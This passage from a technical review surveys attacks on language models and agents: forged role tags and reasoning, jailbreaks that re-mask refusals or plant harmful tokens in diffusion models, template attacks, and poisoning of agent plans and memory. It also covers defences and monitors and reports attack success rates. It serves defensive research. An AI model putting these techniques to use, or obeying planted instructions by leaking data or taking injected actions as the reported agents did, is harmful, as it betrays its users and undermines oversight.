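A more thorough version of this defence works in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. A model normally has a single reserved token for each role tag. If someone types the same characters on a web page, the company running the model decides whether the tokenizer converts them into that reserved token or into several ordinary ones.

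Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured how much this choice matters. Breaking up a tag also makes the prompt a few tokens longer, so they compared it with a version that kept the reserved tokens and had the same number of extra tokens elsewhere:

$$\Delta = \text{ASR}(\text{reserved tokens, same length}) - \text{ASR}(\text{ordinary tokens}),$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. The difference was between 39 and 66 percentage points on Llama 3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS. On Qwen3-8B it was only 8 points, because that model worked out from the text what the tags were supposed to mean. When the researchers suppressed its reasoning, the difference grew to 50 points. In this case, the ability to reason made the defence less effective.

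The standard software option for breaking up tags also has a serious gap, because it covers only the tokens that a model's developer has labelled as special. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found 67 different tokenizer configurations. In 33 of them, the option left the tags for tool messages intact. An attacker can also search for ordinary tokens that the model represents in nearly the same way as the reserved ones, and the researchers found such substitutes in three of the four model families. Breaking up tags also doesn't stop forged reasoning that relies on style alone.

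### Can a detector recognise forged reasoning?

Illendula and colleagues suggest training a classifier to flag outside text that resembles the model's reasoning. They did not build one, but Ye and colleagues' results suggest one might work, because an attacker who removes the reasoning style to evade the classifier also loses most of the attack's effectiveness.

The attacker might find a compromise, though. Replacing the pronouns lowered the success rate by only 3 percentage points, and an attacker could test many small changes of this kind. In a related attack, where the forged reasoning is in an agent's memory, *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) reports that a detector that stopped all the basic forgeries gave almost no protection against reworded ones. A style classifier would also have to allow legitimate documents that contain model reasoning, such as published transcripts.

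A company that runs a model can check for forged text by looking at the model's internal activations instead of the wording. The company always knows which text came from a tool, so it can raise an alarm when a role probe assigns that text to a different source. Edelman and colleagues improved on the original probes by training theirs on fake conversations made of random tokens. The new probes separated successful forgeries from clean text almost perfectly while wrongly flagging at most 1% of clean cases, and they did better than classifiers trained on real examples of injections.

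The researchers first tried asking the model who wrote each passage. This worked until the attacker included an instruction to say that the whole message came from a tool. Gemma 4 31B then missed almost all the forgeries, but the probes still caught them.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, got much weaker results from an adapted version of the original probes. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored 0.71 on Qwen3.6 and 0.77 on Gemma 4. On successful attacks, the probes scored 0.82 and 0.80, while a method that tracks whether the model's attention moves away from the user's task scored 0.95 and 0.89.

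These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Edelman and colleagues. Many of Gupta and Tembey's attacks did not imitate another role, and their probes looked for text resembling a system message. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their own detector can catch only attacks that rely on role confusion. They tested it on forged user messages, so its performance on forged reasoning is still unknown.

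### Can training teach a model who wrote what?

Developers could show a model many forgeries during training and reward it for ignoring them. Edelman and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.5-27B. Before the training, misleading content and fake tags both fooled the model completely. After training on misleading content, it handled new examples of that content very well. But its accuracy on fake tags rose to at most 36%, and it did not improve at all on imitations of Qwen's own tags. Training on fake tags gave it no protection against misleading content.

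A developer would therefore have to train against both kinds of forgery, and perhaps against other untried ones. Ye and colleagues also warn that if a model learns to distrust text that sounds like reasoning, but still can't tell where the text came from, it may start to distrust its own reasoning. They did not test this, but a similar effect appeared when a warning about tampering made Claude Opus 4.5 abandon more of its genuine answers.

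Other researchers have changed the models' design, for example by marking every token with a signal that identifies its role. They report better resistance to prompt injection but, according to Edelman and colleagues, did not test their designs against forged tags.

### Checking what the agent does

Illendula and colleagues also recommend checking an agent's tool calls, not just its final reply. In their experiment, an agent asked to summarise a document opened a connection to another computer or uploaded code, neither of which a summary requires. Such a check has the advantage of not depending on how the forged text sounds, but the researchers did not test it.

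It would be harder to apply when the harmful action looks like part of the job. Dziemian and colleagues designed their competition around such actions. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to look for urgent emails, and the planted text contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. An email agent might make that tool call many times a day, so a monitor could catch the attack only by identifying this message as important.

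## What happens when a diffusion language model's draft is altered between denoising steps?

An ordinary language model writes its reply from left to right, so a word's position determines when the model chooses it. A diffusion language model works on the whole reply at once over a series of denoising steps, so an attacker can choose both which part of the draft to alter and at which step to alter it.

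On each pass, LLaDA predicts a token for every blank, and the sampler, the software that runs the denoising loop, keeps only the most confident predictions. If $C$ is the set of blanks that the sampler fills on a given pass, and $\hat{x}_i$ is the model's prediction at position $i$, the draft changes by the rule

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} \hat{x}_i & \text{if } i \in C, \\ x_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

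Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Token Positions* that the model also computes predictions for positions it has already filled, but the sampler normally ignores them. An early token therefore stays even if later context makes it look wrong.

Refusals form very early in denoising. Wang and colleagues tracked the words "sorry" and "can't" in two safety-trained models, LLaDA and Dream. These words most often became the model's top prediction within the first 8% of passes, at positions near the start of the reply. Singh found that after 16 of 64 passes, LLaDA had committed an average of 8.5 refusal tokens and Dream 3.1.

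The effect of safety training also fades during generation. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of a safety-trained LLaDA model with those of its base model, as Qi and colleagues had done for ordinary models. The predictions differed sharply over the first few tokens generated and then converged. This happened whether the sampler filled the blanks from left to right, by confidence or at random, so the weakness depends on when a token is filled in and not only on its position.

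### Planting words from a harmful answer

In *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* (ICLR 2026), Yamabe and Sakuma measured what happens when affirmative words appear partway through generation. They had a model without safety training answer 100 harmful requests. At a chosen step, they replaced the target model's predicted reply to each request with the harmful answer. The sampler then blanked most of that answer as usual, and the target model continued from what was left.

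When LLaDA generates 128 tokens in 128 steps, an attacker who intervenes at step 1 plants a single token. That token alone raised the rate of harmful replies, as judged by GPT-4o, from 2% to 21% in one experiment and to 17% in a later average over three runs. Planting four tokens raised the rate to 44%, and planting sixteen raised it to 89%. A separate safety classifier gave somewhat lower rates with the same pattern.

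The early interventions are the most informative. At step 32 the success rate was 97%, but a quarter of the finished reply came from the planted answer, so the judge was partly grading the attacker's own text. The attacker also needs a harmful answer before starting, so the attack is more useful for testing the model than for getting new harmful information. Yamabe and Sakuma call the attacker hypothetical and use the attack mainly for measurement.

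Even harmless planted words can make the model less likely to refuse. In a smaller test on one request, Yamabe and Sakuma put a single word in the middle of a blank reply and measured how likely the model was to refuse. Words that suggest a sequence of steps, such as "finally", lowered the probability most. Some unrelated words, such as "mountain", also lowered it. The names of weapons had no consistent effect, perhaps because refusals often mention them. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that a word makes refusal less likely if it rarely occurs in refusals.

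### Using the same weakness without touching the draft

Yamabe and Sakuma also considered an attacker who controls only the request. Greedy Coordinate Gradient searches for a string to append to the request. It is hard to run on a diffusion model because the sampler can reach the same reply by a huge number of random paths.

They avoided the problem by looking only at the first pass. If $q$ is the request, $s$ the appended string, $r$ the harmful reply and $r_0$ the blank draft, the search maximises

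$$\log \pi_\theta(\tilde{r}_1 = r \mid q \oplus s,\, r_0),$$

the probability that the model's very first prediction of the whole reply is $r$. Because early tokens have so much influence, improving the first prediction should improve the final reply. The method succeeded on 58% of requests with LLaDA, compared with 20% for a version that averaged over sampled paths, and took 0.2 hours per request instead of 4.3.

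They justify the shortcut with a theorem that the log-probability of the final reply is at least $1/T$ times this quantity, where $T$ is the number of steps. As printed, the bound can't be right in general. If a model chooses each of two tokens by a coin flip, one per step, any particular reply has a probability of 1/4, both on the first pass and at the end, but the bound would require at least 1/2. Removing the factor $1/T$ fixes this example. The factor doesn't affect which string the search prefers or the measured success rates.

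Yamabe and Sakuma describe this attacker as more realistic. However, the search for an adversarial string uses gradients, which require a copy of the model's weights, and anyone with a copy can also edit the draft. The method would be most useful if a string found on an open model also worked on a hosted one.

### Erasing a refusal that has already formed

Singh's attack, from April 2026, removes the model's refusal after it has formed. The model runs normally for 16 of 64 passes. The attack then turns the first 20 positions of the reply back into blanks, writes an affirmative opening of up to 12 tokens there, and lets the run continue. On 159 harmful requests, the attack succeeded 76.1% of the time on LLaDA, 74.2% on LLaDA-1.5 and 81.8% on Dream.

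Neither half of the attack worked well alone on LLaDA. Re-masking without inserting a new opening succeeded 4.4% of the time, because the model wrote almost the same refusal again, with only about 3% of tokens differing from an undisturbed run. Inserting the opening without re-masking the rest of the window succeeded 5.7% of the time. Singh attributes this low rate to refusal tokens just after the inserted text, which contradicted it.

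This doesn't mean that an attacker always needs both. Wang and colleagues placed a short affirmative phrase in the draft before the first pass, when there was no refusal to erase, and tried it at several positions:

| Where the phrase begins | Harmful replies, LLaDA | Harmful replies, Dream |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| At the start | 93.9% | 74.1% |
| An eighth of the way in | 71.9% | 31.6% |
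| A quarter of the way in | 51.1% | 20.5% |
| Halfway | 38.3% | 5.1% |
| Three quarters of the way in | 29.7% | 5.1% |

The phrase at the start is a prefill, and it succeeded on LLaDA without re-masking. The requests, judge and wording differed from Singh's, but timing is the most likely reason for the gap between 93.9% and 5.7%. Re-masking matters to an attacker who intervenes after the refusal has formed, but someone who controls the whole run can avoid needing it by writing the opening first.

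An ordinary prefill sets only the start of a reply, so it cannot plant text at later positions. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, LLaDA's reply began with a normal refusal but gave harmful instructions around the phrase planted further down, so a filter that read only the opening would have passed it.

Singh's attack worked at any time from pass 4 to pass 48, succeeding on 82% to 92% of a subset of 50 requests. On LLaDA, success fell from 94% for 64-token replies to 52% for 512-token replies, as the inserted opening became a smaller part of the reply. Length hardly affected success on Dream. The attack succeeded least often on requests about chemical and biological weapons, at 42%, compared with at least 75% for every other category. Singh suggests that more safety training on those subjects may be the reason. Trying to improve the attack by optimising the model's predictions made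 it worse, because the replies became incoherent.

### Two problems with the reported results

Singh's figures for similar prefixes are inconsistent. The 76.1% result on LLaDA used prefixes of at most 12 tokens, built from the topic of the request. In a separate comparison of five kinds of prefix, with the same model, number of requests and reply length, topic-based prefixes with the same limit succeeded only 27.7% of the time, while a generic eight-token promise of help succeeded 95.0% of the time. Singh does not explain the difference, and calls the 74–82% results a conservative lower bound even though 27.7% is far below them.

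The 74–82% range is therefore not a reliable estimate for topic-based openings. The evidence that the attack works is stronger, since the generic opening succeeded on 92.5% to 98.1% of requests across the three models. But the tests of each half of the attack on its own appear to have used the topic-based opening, so they don't show how well the generic one would work without re-masking.

Yamabe and Sakuma altered a diffusion model's draft during the run before Singh did, although Singh also claims to be the first to do so. Singh's comparison table lists their attack as needing the same access at the same point in the run, and Singh says that the two attacks share a threat model. Yamabe and Sakuma's attack also discards any refusal that the model had committed, because they define it so that every filled position after the intervention comes from the planted answer.

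Singh adds separate measurements of erasing and replacing, and an attack that needs only a short stock opening. The paper overstates how much this attack differs from Yamabe and Sakuma's earlier one, which it says requires more than 100 tokens and an optimised search. The earlier attack does need a full harmful answer to draw from, but it may plant only one token of that answer. The search is part of a separate attack that Yamabe and Sakuma make through the request.

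### Attacks that submit a template with blanks

Other attackers choose the starting draft and then leave the sampler alone. Wen, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Behind the Mask*, introduced one called DIJA. A helper model turns a harmful request into a partly completed document, with ordinary text around runs of mask tokens, and the target fills the gaps. If $p$ is the template and $M$ the set of blanks, they write the distribution of the result as

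$$P(y \mid p) = \prod_{t \in M} P(y_t \mid p_{\setminus t}) \prod_{t \notin M} \delta(y_t = p_t),$$

where $p_{\setminus t}$ is the template without position $t$, and $\delta$ is 1 if the output matches the template at that position and 0 otherwise. The second product means that the model can't change any of the attacker's text. It also has nowhere natural to put a refusal, since the blanks sit inside a document that is already answering the request. A related attack called PAD does something simpler, placing a few headings of the kind found in a list of steps at regular intervals through an otherwise blank reply.

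Singh classifies these as attacks on the input, while Yamabe and Sakuma say that they intervene in the denoising process. The attacker needs a service that accepts mask tokens, or some other way to set the starting draft. They do not need access between passes, so a check for changes during the run would not detect these attacks.

An attacker can use a harmful answer as a template by blanking part of it and having the model fill in the gaps. Gan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on LLaDA in *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates*. The attack succeeded 97.75% of the time with 30% of the tokens blank and 85.5% of the time with 90% blank. The first figure is not very informative, because the attacker supplied most of the text. The second is more striking, because one token in ten was usually enough to guide the model back to harmful content.

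The full method first jailbreaks an ordinary model to get an answer, keeps every fifth token, and has another model blank any remaining harmful words. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, it succeeded on 76.0% with LLaDA and 76.5% with Dream, compared with about 60% for DIJA on both. On another benchmark, though, GPT-4o rated DIJA's replies slightly more harmful on all four models. As with Yamabe and Sakuma's attack, the attacker must already have an answer from another source. The method may still matter if the diffusion model adds detail or corrects mistakes, but a high success rate at restoring harmful replies doesn't show that it does.

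### What about image generators?

A similar question arises with image editors, where a user can supply part of a picture for the model to complete. The partial picture serves as the template, and a safety filter that checks only the written request may not account for it.

The results on text do not carry over directly to image generators. Most image generators adjust the whole picture at each step and have no refusal words for an attacker to erase, whereas LLaDA fixes one token after another. In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) briefly discuss text-to-image models and conclude that their explanation of jailbreaks applies only partly to models that do not fill in masks. They experiment only on text, so they do not measure the risk of starting from a user's partial image.

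### Training a model to recover from a bad draft

Ordinary safety training starts a diffusion model from a blank reply, so the model never practises refusing once harmful text is in the draft. Yamabe and Sakuma's defence, Recovery Alignment, makes it practise. For each training example, they plant part of a harmful answer $r$ at step $t$, let the model finish the reply, and have a reward model $R$ score the result for safety and usefulness. Training then maximises the expected score

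$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(q, r_T)\right], \quad r_t \sim m_t(\cdot \mid r), \quad r_T \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, r_t),$$

where $m_t$ is the sampler's rule for blanking tokens and $r_T$ the finished reply. They move the intervention later as training goes on, so the model begins with easy recoveries and meets harder ones gradually.

To find out whether the bad drafts mattered, they also ran the same training from blank replies only. These are the success rates on LLaDA:

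| Attack | No extra training | Trained from blank replies | Recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Harmful answer planted at step 1 | 17.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| Planted at step 4 | 44.0% | 22.0% | 1.3% |
| Planted at step 8 | 68.7% | 49.0% | 3.0% |
| Planted at step 16 | 88.7% | 76.7% | 8.3% |
| Planted at step 32 | 96.7% | 92.3% | 50.7% |
| PAD template | 67.3% | 40.7% | 1.0% |
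| DIJA template | 92.0% | 82.3% | 35.7% |
| Optimised string in the request | 58.0% | 25.0% | 11.3% |

The improvement came from training on bad drafts. This training also helped against attacks it didn't include, such as conversational jailbreaks, although one attack that disguises requests inside other tasks still succeeded 72% of the time. LLaDA's average score on 11 tests of general ability barely changed, but its score on one coding test fell from 22.0% to 17.1%. The training took about 16 hours on four high-end graphics processors.

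The result at step 32 is weak because a quarter of the reply is by then fixed text from a harmful answer, and the model can only write around it. Training on even later interventions didn't solve this, since the model learned to earn rewards with meaningless replies. A model that can overwrite its own committed tokens, as LLaDA2.1 can, might recover better, but Yamabe and Sakuma did not test one.

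Results were also worse on MMaDA, a diffusion model that complied with about 80% of harmful requests before any attack. DIJA still succeeded on 70% of requests after the model had recovery training. Nobody has reported how Recovery Alignment performs against Singh's attack. It might help, since Singh's attack also leaves the model with a bad draft. But the continuous opening in that draft differs from the scattered tokens seen in training.

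### Training a model to stop

A2D, a defence by Jeung and colleagues, teaches the model to fill blanks in harmful text with the end-of-sequence token, which normally marks where a reply ends. They took harmful answers, blanked random portions and made this token the correct prediction for every blank. To preserve normal behaviour, they also trained the model to restore the original words in safe answers.

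On LLaDA, this defence cut the success rate of the template attack DIJA from 82.9% to 1.3%, and that of an ordinary prefill from 69.6% to 1.9%. On Dream, both fell to zero. Jeung and colleagues also gave the defended models harmful answers that were complete except for one missing sentence, and the models almost never filled it in. The models still answered harmless questions that sounded dangerous, although LLaDA's compliance with long requests of this kind fell from 55.7% to 47.1%.

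Singh then trained LLaDA with A2D's published code and attacked it partway through a run. The attack succeeded 89.9% of the time, compared with 76.1% on the original model. Singh's explanation is that an ordinary refusal leaves several words of apology in the draft, and the ones outside the 20 positions that the attacker blanks work against the new opening. A model that refuses by ending the text leaves no such words.

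That explanation is plausible, but the evidence Singh offers for it is the higher success rate, which is the result it was meant to explain. Examining the tokens that the A2D model had committed by pass 16 would be a better test. The baseline is also uncertain, because the generic opening succeeded 95.0% of the time on the undefended model, more than the 89.9% that Singh reports for A2D. The results are good evidence that A2D does not stop this attack, but whether it makes the model more vulnerable depends on which opening is used for the comparison.

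The defence cut the success rate of ordinary prefills to 1.9%, so it is also puzzling that it fails so badly when attackers insert the same kind of text later. The attacks differed in timing, the text around the opening and the judge. Running both attacks on one copy of the defended model would help to separate these explanations.

### Changing how the sampler fills the blanks

Some defences leave the weights alone and change which tokens the sampler keeps. Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, found that always keeping the most confident predictions can favour harmful words over slightly less confident refusals. DiffuGuard therefore adds randomness to the ranking. It scores each prediction as

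$$(1-\alpha_n)\,\text{confidence} + \alpha_n R, \qquad \alpha_n = \alpha_0\left(1 - \frac{n-1}{N-1}\right),$$

where $R$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $n$ the current pass and $N$ the total. The randomness is greatest at the start, when refusals form, and disappears by the end, which limits the damage to the quality of the text.

The second part of DiffuGuard checks for templates by comparing the model's internal activity on the plain request with its activity on the request plus template. If the two differ too much, the sampler blanks random parts of the first block of text, forbids the tokens that were there, and has the model fill the gaps again. To remove harmful text, the defence reopens committed tokens, which is the same operation Singh's attack uses to remove a refusal.

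DiffuGuard reduced DIJA's success rate from 98.7% to 51.9% on LLaDA and from 99.2% to 6.9% on Dream. Nearly all of the improvement on LLaDA came from the second part, since DIJA still succeeded 98.1% of the time with only the added randomness. Adding a written safety reminder to the prompt lowered the success rate on LLaDA further, to 39.0%.

DiffuGuard's template check would probably miss Singh's attack, because the check examines the first pass, before Singh's attacker has changed anything. Bach and colleagues found that the check detected templates perfectly but did no better than chance at detecting Yamabe and Sakuma's attack.

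Wang and colleagues propose Refusal-Aware Early Commitment, which commits a refusal once its signal appears and persists, before other words displace it. They found that a refusal signal arose in 98% of the runs in which LLaDA gave an unsafe answer, but the sampler committed a refusal in only 4.1% of those runs, compared with 98% of safe runs. They report that the method lowers attack success on LLaDA and Dream while largely preserving usefulness.

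Timing seems to be critical. Wang and colleagues found that forcing the sampler to commit a single refusal word helped two base models in the first few passes but had little effect after pass 8. Timing may not explain the whole decline, because the test changed nothing if the model was no longer predicting that word. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by forcing "Sorry" into the first position whatever the model predicted, and also found that forcing it earlier worked better.

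Committing a refusal early should help against a request that hides its purpose. It offers little protection against an attacker who can re-mask tokens, because they can erase the refusal from the draft. Singh's attack succeeded even though LLaDA had usually already committed an apology.

*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) combines re-masking with steering, or pushing a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Singh cites a 2025 finding by Shnaidman and colleagues that steering has the most influence in the early denoising passes. If so, steering may be least effective against an attacker who waits until later passes to alter the draft.

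### Can the sampler detect the edit?

An obvious test is to count the blanks, which should never increase during a normal run. Singh tried this and caught only 7 of 50 attacks. The attacker blanks 20 positions but immediately fills up to 12, and some of the 20 may have been blank already, so the total often changes too little to notice. Singh attributes this test to DiffuGuard, but DiffuGuard, Li and colleagues' two-part defence, doesn't rely on counting blanks, so the poor result isn't evidence against it. Checking each position separately would be stricter, because it would reveal a committed token that vanished or changed even if the total stayed the same.

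Singh's other test was more successful. It records the model's top predictions for the opening just before the intervention, then raises an alarm if more than half no longer match the draft. It caught all 50 attacks and raised no false alarms in 50 clean runs, though with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be almost 6%. Singh argues that an attacker can't evade the test, because an opening that matched the model's predictions would itself be a refusal. But this argument covers only the opening, and an attacker could instead plant a phrase halfway through the reply. Wang and colleagues found that this still worked on LLaDA more than a third of the time.

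Neither test proves where a token came from. Singh suggests that future samplers might verify this cryptographically. A sampler that kept a protected record of every token it committed could also detect changes by comparing the record with the draft, rather than inferring them from the model's predictions. It would need to record its own corrections too, or it would flag DiffuGuard's repairs as an attack.

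Bach and colleagues look for signs of an attack in the model's predictions. Before the first pass, they add up the probability of typical refusal words and divide it by that of typical compliance words:

$$R_0 = \frac{\sum_i P_{\text{ref},i}}{\sum_i P_{\text{comp},i}},$$

where $i$ runs over the blank positions. A high ratio suggests that the model recognises the request as harmful. Two further signals track how quickly the predictions change during the run, one across the whole vocabulary and one from refusal words towards compliance words.

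Together, the three signals ranked attacks above harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96, depending on the attack and model. But the first signal detects only harmful requests. It is measured before the edit, so it gives edited and unedited runs the same score. Any detector that checks the model's state only before decoding has this limitation, including the jailbreak detector proposed in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026). The other two signals can detect the edit itself. On LLaDA, they scored 0.91 and 0.92 for an answer planted at step 8, but only about 0.6 for one planted at step 1.

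Bach and colleagues argue that the signals cover every possible attack, because moving a draft from refusal to compliance requires some minimum amount of change, which must show up either at the start or along the way. Their theorem establishes a minimum under its assumptions, but it doesn't guarantee that the minimum is large enough to trigger an alarm. In their tests, the one template that escaped detection on LLaDA was also too weak to produce a useful harmful answer. They varied only the number of planted headings and the time of the intervention, and they leave attackers who optimise against the detector to future work.

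### Which defences remain when the attacker runs the sampler?

An attacker who runs LLaDA or Dream on their own machine can leave out DiffuGuard, early commitment and every detector, because these are all part of the sampler or run beside it. The only defence left is one stored in the weights, and the attacker can avoid that too by using an undefended version of the model, if the developer has already released one.

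Of the two trained defences, Recovery Alignment has better evidence that it resists edits made during a run. When an answer was planted at step 16, the attack succeeded only 8.3% of the time, whereas A2D failed against Singh's attack. But an attacker who controls the sampler can wait until step 32 to plant the answer, and recovery then fails half the time. The attacker could also let the model recover, blank the new refusal and try again as often as they like. Yamabe and Sakuma trained the model to recover from one intervention per reply, so its resistance to repeated interventions is unknown.

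On a hosted service, the company runs the sampler and can use all of these defences together. Customers may be able to watch the draft, as they can with Mercury 2, but that alone does not let them change it. They could still try an optimised request, or a template if the service accepts text with blanks. A2D is the strongest tested defence against templates. It fails against Singh's attack, but that matters much less if customers cannot edit the draft between passes.

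## How are an agent's notes, plans and memory corrupted?

An agent's notes can outlast the reply, the task and even the conversation, whereas a diffusion model's draft stops mattering once the model finishes its reply. The agent writes these notes and reads them back later, usually without rechecking them.

Suppose a chess club's agent is organising an evening for 30 people. It notes that the library room holds 12 people and the town hall holds 40. Someone then changes the 12 to 42. The agent books the library because it is cheaper, sends out invitations with that address, and writes in its summary that the room is suitable for 30. Each step is reasonable given the altered note. Correcting the number afterwards would not fix the booking, the invitations or the summary.

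How far the mistake spreads depends on where the false number is. If it is in only one model call, a later call with the right number might correct it. If it is in the scratchpad, it lasts until the task ends. If the agent saves it to long-term memory, it can return whenever the club plans another event, and if several clubs share that memory, they may all book a room that is too small. Chu similarly sorts attacks by whether they last for one model call, one session or several sessions. None of the benchmarks in that survey, which covers work up to April 2026, tested attacks that last across sessions.

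### Starting with a harmless request

An attacker without write access can still influence the scratchpad through the text that tools return. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Breaking ReAct Agents* on ReAct agents, which write a thought before each action. Their attack uses the foot-in-the-door technique from psychology, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. The attacker hides two requests in something the agent will read, such as a bug report. One is harmless, like a simple sum, and the other is malicious.

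The researchers ran 510 attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark, each aimed at a single harmful action. They also tested what happens when the attacker can write the agent's first thought after it reads the planted text. These are the success rates:

| What the attacker supplies | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request only | 30.3% | 70.5% | 57.5% | 9.3% |
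| Sum and malicious request, agent has a calculator | 71.8% | 96.0% | 93.9% | 65.5% |
| Sum and malicious request, agent has no calculator | 49.3% | 78.9% | 59.0% | 40.5% |
| Malicious request, and a thought that plans to obey it | 98.3% | 77.6% | 79.7% | 95.4% |
| Both requests, and a thought that plans to obey both | 99.2% | 97.0% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| Both requests, and a thought that mentions only the sum | 96.4% | 96.5% | 95.9% | 83.3% |

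Nakash and colleagues conclude that these agents judge a request mainly while writing the thought, and rarely reconsider once the thought includes an action. Some agents wrote an objection in the thought but carried out the action anyway. But a thought that mentioned only the sum worked nearly as well as one that planned the harmful action, so part of the effect seems to come from getting the agent to follow any instruction from the attacker.

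The table probably understates the effect on some models, because it leaves out runs in which the agent produced no valid output. Llama 3.1 gave a valid output in 51% of runs with the malicious request alone, compared with 89% when a harmless request for one of its available tools came first. Across all runs, valid or not, putting the harmless request first raised the attack's success rate from about 36% to 81%, averaged over eight such tools.

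The result for tools the agent lacks is less reliable. The calculator was one of the best of the eight tools the researchers tried. On average, requests for missing tools slightly lowered the success rate on both Llama models. All four models are also old now.

### Changing the plan

Patlan and colleagues distinguish plan injection from attacks on the prompt, the web pages or the stored history. It changes the list of steps that the agent has set itself. If $P$ is that list, the agent works from

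$$c^{*} = (p, d, k, h, P \oplus \delta_P),$$

where $\delta_P$ is the inserted step and the user's request $p$ is unchanged.

The researchers tested two open-source agents running on GPT-4o. Browser-use chooses each step based on the user's goal and the record of past steps. Agent-E has a planner that divides the task into steps, passes them to a separate browsing component, and reviews the plan after each step. Agent-E keeps no history between tasks, so the researchers altered its plan during a task.

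The success of attacks on Agent-E depended heavily on the attacker's aim. Steps that told the agent to express a particular opinion worked 70.7% of the time when they were unrelated to the user's task and 94.7% when they were worded to fit it. Steps that told the agent to answer a factual question wrongly never worked when unrelated to the task, and worked 18.7% of the time when worded to fit it. Hao and colleagues' edited reasoning also worked well on questions with no correct answer, such as who the greatest scientists were.

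Attempts to leak private data never worked when they used a step unrelated to the task. A related step worked 35.6% of the time, and a chain of plausible steps leading from the task to the leak worked 53.3% of the time.

The researchers then compared plan injection with prompt injection on 45 web tasks, where the attacker wanted the user's name, date of birth and address. With no defences, both attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. Marking all web content as data and adding safety instructions made prompt injection succeed far less often, but a single change to Agent-E's plan still succeeded 46% of the time, and a similar change to Browser-use's memory up to 63%. Marking web content does little to stop plan injection because the model receives the plan as the agent's own work.

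These rates apply to an attacker who can read the agent's record as well as change it, because a language model wrote each injection to suit what the agent was doing at that moment.

### Planting memories through ordinary questions

Some attackers can manipulate other people's agents without breaking into any storage. Patlan and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers sent messages to ElizaOS, a platform for financial agents. The platform saved the messages in a conversation history shared between users. When other users later made a cryptocurrency transfer, the agent read the planted messages and sent the money to the attacker's wallet.

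*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more general attack of this kind, called MINJA. It targets agents that save each question with the reasoning they used to answer it. When a new question arrives, these agents retrieve the most similar records and use them as examples.

In one test, the attacker wants a medical agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a false explanation that A's data is now stored under B. The agent repeats this claim in its reasoning, looks up B, and saves the question and reasoning to memory. The attacker then asks similar questions, shortening the explanation each time, and the agent fills in the missing part after retrieving the earlier records. Eventually, memory contains normal-looking questions about A with reasoning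 that leads to B. When a later user asks about A, the agent is likely to retrieve these records.

The researchers tried this on a medical agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, with 10 or 15 attack questions per target. On average, the agents produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attack questions, and then went wrong in the way the attacker intended on 76.8% of later questions about the target. The second figure ranged from 57.0% on one set of medical records to 98.9% for the shopping agent running on GPT-4o.

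The memories in these tests were very small. The agents started with at most four records, and other users added only 30 or 50 unrelated questions during the attack. As the number of unrelated questions rose from 25 to 100, success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on the medical dataset where the attack was weaker, but stayed above 80% on the other medical dataset and the shopping agent. A busy service might hold many thousands of records, so it is unclear how well the attack would work there without many more questions from the attacker.

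MINJA also requires many users to share the agent's memory. Dong and colleagues say this is common in existing agents because a larger pool of past cases gives better examples. They also cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, but that lets OpenAI train on a user's conversations, which is different from letting one user's agent retrieve another user's records.

### Planting a memory in one message

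*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrupts an agent's memory with only one message. Most of the message is a long passage of keywords and typical questions about a broad topic, such as health, so that the agent retrieves it when someone asks about that topic. The rest is a short string that makes the model produce an output the attacker chose.

They found the string with a version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the search method used in older jailbreaks. A string optimised in the ordinary way never worked. The attacker cannot know which other memories the agent will retrieve, or where the planted one will appear among them, so this version looks for a string that works on average across many prompts of different lengths and at many positions.

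The attack has to succeed twice, so its overall rate is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

On MemoryOS, a memory system for agents, this came to $0.465 \times 0.766 \approx 35.6\%$, and on MemGPT, another memory system, it was 18.1%. The retrieval rate fell from 61.4% for the first question on the topic to 35.4% over the first 50. The main tests used synthetic conversations, but the attack also worked when the memory contained real ones, with an overall rate of 46.0% for the first question about health and 40.7% for the first about finance.

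The search needs the weights of the model that runs the agent, or of a closely related model. A string made for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed completely on the 3- and 14-billion versions. Searching on two sizes at once raised the success rate after retrieval to 36.8% on the 3-billion version and 64.2% on the 14-billion version. Joining three strings, each made for a different model family, produced a string that worked on all three families. These results don't show that the attack would work on a closed model. Tian and colleagues did not test memory systems that rewrite conversations before saving them, and the rewriting might destroy the string.

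The attacker doesn't have to be a user, because a compromised tool could return an email containing the message. The agent would save it, and repairing the tool would not remove the saved record.

### Relays that rewrite the agent's instructions

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains why an agent has to trust the relay, also called a router, that connects it to a model. The relay ends the encrypted connection from the user's machine and opens a new one to the provider, so it handles every prompt, reply and tool result as plain text. The agent can't tell whether a reply is exactly what the provider sent. If the relay adds a tool call, the agent runs and records it, and the next request presents the call to the model as the model's own.

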